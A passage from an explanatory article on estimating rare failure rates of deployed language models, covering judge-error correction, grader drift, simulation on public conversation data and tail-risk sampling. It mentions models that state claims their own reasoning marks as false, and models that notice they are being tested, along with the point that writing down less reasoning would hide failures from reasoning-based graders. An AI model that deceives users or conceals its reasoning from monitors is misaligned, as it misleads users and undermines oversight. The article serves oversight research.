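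At a true rate of 50%, the judge cuts the error to about a quarter. At 1%, the bounded method is six to eight times worse than counting, and even reporting zero every time would be off by only one point. The average estimate of 1.8%, with a typical error of 7.7 points, suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. About a dozen estimates near 70% among the 1,000 runs would produce both figures. This probably happens because 100 human labels contain no failures 37% of the time, and then they give no information about the judge's sensitivity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the data identify the rates only weakly when one class is nearly absent from the labels.

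A prior on the prevalence, or on the sensitivity from earlier calibration work, would probably prevent such accidents, because the data would have to outweigh the prior to produce an estimate near 70%. Shen and colleagues mention two Bayesian versions of prediction-powered inference that use prior information about the judge's errors, by Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) and by Cortinovis and Caron (2025). Shen's tests measure squared error, not interval coverage. Neither judge-correction study tests a prevalence between zero and 1%, and the simulations by Chen and colleagues described earlier stopped at 10%. All of OpenAI's published rates for GPT-5.4 are in this untested range.

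### What the graders and samples cannot reach

Any correction for grader error assumes that the grader's error rates are stable. OpenAI reused graders that it had validated for its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. ChatGPT's traffic keeps changing, and weekly flagged rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. The flagged rates alone can't show whether the model's failures or the grader's false alarms changed.

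Several graders also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, the working notes it produces before a reply. The grader for fabricated facts, for example, looks for claims that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are not. If a later model wrote down less of its reasoning, the grader's sensitivity would fall, and so would the flagged rate, even if the model misled users just as often. Flagged evaluation awareness, which counts replies in which the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a test, dropped from 10.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have suspected tests less often, or it may have written down its suspicions less often.

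Outside researchers can see neither OpenAI's production conversations nor its models' full reasoning. Williams and colleagues tried the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. For the conduct categories, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Public conversations would let outsiders compare models from different developers on equal terms, but the counts for the rarest failures would be very small. At a rate of 4 per 100,000, a sample of this size contains about four failures, and a model that failed half as often would still produce four or more in about one sample in seven.

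Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. If the simulation found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. Over 100 million real conversations, the failure would happen ten times on average.

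One suggestion is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and correct for this afterwards, much as YouTube does with high-scoring videos. *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), is among the research on this approach. The approach cannot help with failures that require a tool or ability that no earlier conversation involved.

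The gain also depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous subjects, and a company simulates a million of those without finding a failure. The upper limit for that group is 3 per million, which contributes only 3 per 100 million to the overall rate. The other 99% of conversations need a limit too, and a million simulations of those without a failure would only give a limit of about 3 per million. To claim a lower overall rate, the company has to assume that ordinary conversations almost never go wrong. That assumption is a prior that a sample of a million conversations is too small to test.
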